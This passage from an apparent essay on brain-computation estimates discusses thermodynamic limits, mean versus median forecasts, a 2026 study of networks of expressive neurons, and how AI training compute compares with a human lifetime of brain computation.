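A simulation of the brain could need more arithmetic than the ceiling. Tracking every molecule in a cup of still water would take vastly more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, although the water isn't computing anything. An estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for a metabolic model of the brain therefore breaks no physical law, but it does mean that most of the arithmetic would go into details that the brain does not use as information.

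The ceiling is a stronger constraint on the computing power needed to match the brain's task performance. The brain performs its tasks with at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures per second, and a single floating-point operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that these tasks require more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows, but he does not consider the argument airtight. One gap is that Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for operations that erase nothing. A brain that did much of its computing reversibly could therefore do more than the ceiling implies, although that seems unlikely in warm, noisy tissue.

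The brain probably operates far below the thermodynamic limit. Carlsmith cites Laughlin and colleagues (1998), who estimated that synapses and cells use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If that held for all 20 watts, the brain would process about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second. A bit is not a FLOP, but these numbers are much closer to Carlsmith's mechanistic range than to the thermodynamic limit.

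### How an unlikely level dominates the average

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% probability to a requirement of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and 10% to 10<sup>21</sup>. The median is 10<sup>15</sup>. The mean is

0.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> ≈ 10<sup>20</sup>.

The mean is 100,000 times the median, and almost all of it comes from the level that the forecaster considers unlikely. The mean is also a poor guide to how much computing power to buy, because a machine that matches it, with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, has the same 90% probability of being enough as one that matches the median, with 10<sup>15</sup>.

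The mean and the median respond differently to evidence. If new experiments cut the probability of 10<sup>21</sup> from 10% to 1%, the mean would fall about tenfold and the median wouldn't change. If they raised it from 10% to 45%, the mean would rise about 4.5-fold and the median still wouldn't change, but it would jump by six orders of magnitude once the probability passed 50%. Two forecasters who report the same median may therefore hold very different views about dendrites.

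Forecasts of dates are less sensitive to the choice of level, because computing power grows roughly exponentially. According to AI Impacts' summary, Sandberg and Bostrom projected in 2008 that supercomputers would reach their 10<sup>18</sup> level in 2019 at the earliest and their 10<sup>25</sup> level in 2044, or about 3.6 years for each order of magnitude. At that rate, a requirement of 10<sup>21</sup> would be met about 21 years later than one of 10<sup>15</sup>, and a 10% chance of such a delay would add only about two years to the expected date. Actual progress may not follow that rate, but averaging dates amounts to averaging exponents, which gives the extreme levels much less influence than averaging the requirements themselves.

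Energy measurements rule out the high firing rates used in older estimates. The small copy of the layer 5 cell removes the best reason for expecting an estimate of 10<sup>21</sup>, at least for a cell with fixed synapses and scattered input. The number of synapses is still uncertain by a factor of ten, and the computation needed for learning is even more uncertain because nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses.

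### Copying a brain and matching its performance

Carlsmith compares estimating the computing power needed to match the brain with planning a bridge. If an existing bridge across a river has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a system that only has to match the brain's performance can use different parts from the ones a copy of the brain would have to keep.

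Recent experiments with artificial networks show that the choice of parts involves a trade-off. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from Expressive Leaky Memory neurons, the kind of unit used in the smallest copy of the layer 5 cell. They could separately vary the number of neurons, the complexity of each neuron and the number of its connections. One task was to add two spoken digits encoded as spikes, and the other was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text.

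Making the network larger in any one of these ways improved its performance. With the total number of parameters fixed, however, the best network was between the extremes of many simple neurons and a few complex ones. On the Wikipedia task, the best network at one number of parameters had 512 neurons with 15 memory values each. When Spieler and colleagues quadrupled the number of parameters, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory values each. The best network was also between the extremes when they fixed the number of FLOPs or the running time instead.

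They explain this with a formula for how much useful information a layer of neurons carries. With P parameters in total, k for the inner workings of each neuron and k<sub>c</sub> for its connections, the layer has N = P/(k + k<sub>c</sub>) neurons and carries

I = ½ Σ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + s(k) · i<sup>−β</sup>) bits, summed over i from 1 to N.

Here s(k) is the signal-to-noise ratio of one neuron, which grows with k up to a limit. The exponent β describes how redundant the neurons are; the larger it is, the less new information each additional neuron contributes.

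As an invented example, suppose a model has 10,000 parameters in total, connections use none of them, s = k/100 and β = 1. A hundred neurons with 100 parameters each together carry 3.3 bits, ten neurons with 1,000 each carry 8.7 bits, and one neuron with all 10,000 carries 3.3 bits. The hundred simple neurons are too noisy, and the single complex one uses parameters for precision that would be more useful in a second neuron.

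The formula, with four fitted constants, reproduced the shapes of the measured curves and how the best design shifted with the budget. Spieler and colleagues fitted the constants to these networks, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. But their separate measurements of the constants were roughly consistent with the fit.

The optimum of 15 to 25 memory values is close to the 15 used in the smallest copy of the layer 5 cell. This may be a coincidence, since the optimum changes with the parameter budget. The study also limits networks by their number of parameters, whereas energy, space and wiring limit a brain. It trained the networks with a method the brain probably does not use.

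If complex neurons are an efficient use of limited resources, the brain may have them even if no task requires them. A system with more units, each simpler than a cortical neuron, could reach the same performance with a somewhat different amount of computation. The computing power needed to reproduce each cortical neuron is then specific to the brain's design, and a forecaster interested in performance can treat it only as an upper bound on what that performance requires.

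### Comparing a lifetime with AI training

Comparing the brain with AI systems avoids the choice of level. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time. The equivalent for an AI model is the computation used to train it, because both include learning. Using a trained model takes much less computation. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions took about 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train and uses 10<sup>10</sup> to classify a picture.

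Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. How that compares with the brain's computation depends on the level at which the brain is assumed to compute.

| Assumed computing power of the brain (FLOP/s) | Operations in 30 years | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in 30-year lifetimes |
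|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.0001 |

Models trained within this limit write complex software and work through difficult mathematics. Their training used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in a lifetime at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Their training might be much more efficient than the brain's learning, but even then, learning these skills would not require that much computation. The models are therefore evidence against very high estimates of the computation needed for the tasks they do well. They don't show how much computation a faithful copy of the brain would need, because they don't simulate its neurons.

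One objection is that the models' abilities are uneven. A system that can prove a theorem may still misjudge a simple picture or handle objects worse than a small child. Carlsmith reports that Christiano expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain's resources nearly optimally. If so, those tasks determine how much computing power is needed to match the whole brain, even if models can do all the others with less. Vision and movement are plausible candidates, since they have been evolving for far longer than mathematical ability.

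The other objection is that models learn from human text, which contains the results of other people's thinking, so they can absorb those results without repeating the work. People also learn from others, but someone who heard and read 30,000 words a day would take in only about 330 million in 30 years, while large language models train on trillions. Fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations were enough with that much data, and a system that had to learn from one person's experience might need more. The comparison is also unfair to AI in one respect, because the 10<sup>24</sup> operations don't include the evolution that shaped the brain before birth.

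Both objections limit the comparison but don't invalidate it. A training run of under 10<sup>26</sup> operations shows directly how much computation is enough for work that leaves a large written record, such as programming. The estimate for skills with no such record, such as repairing a machine by hand, still depends mostly on assumptions about neurons.
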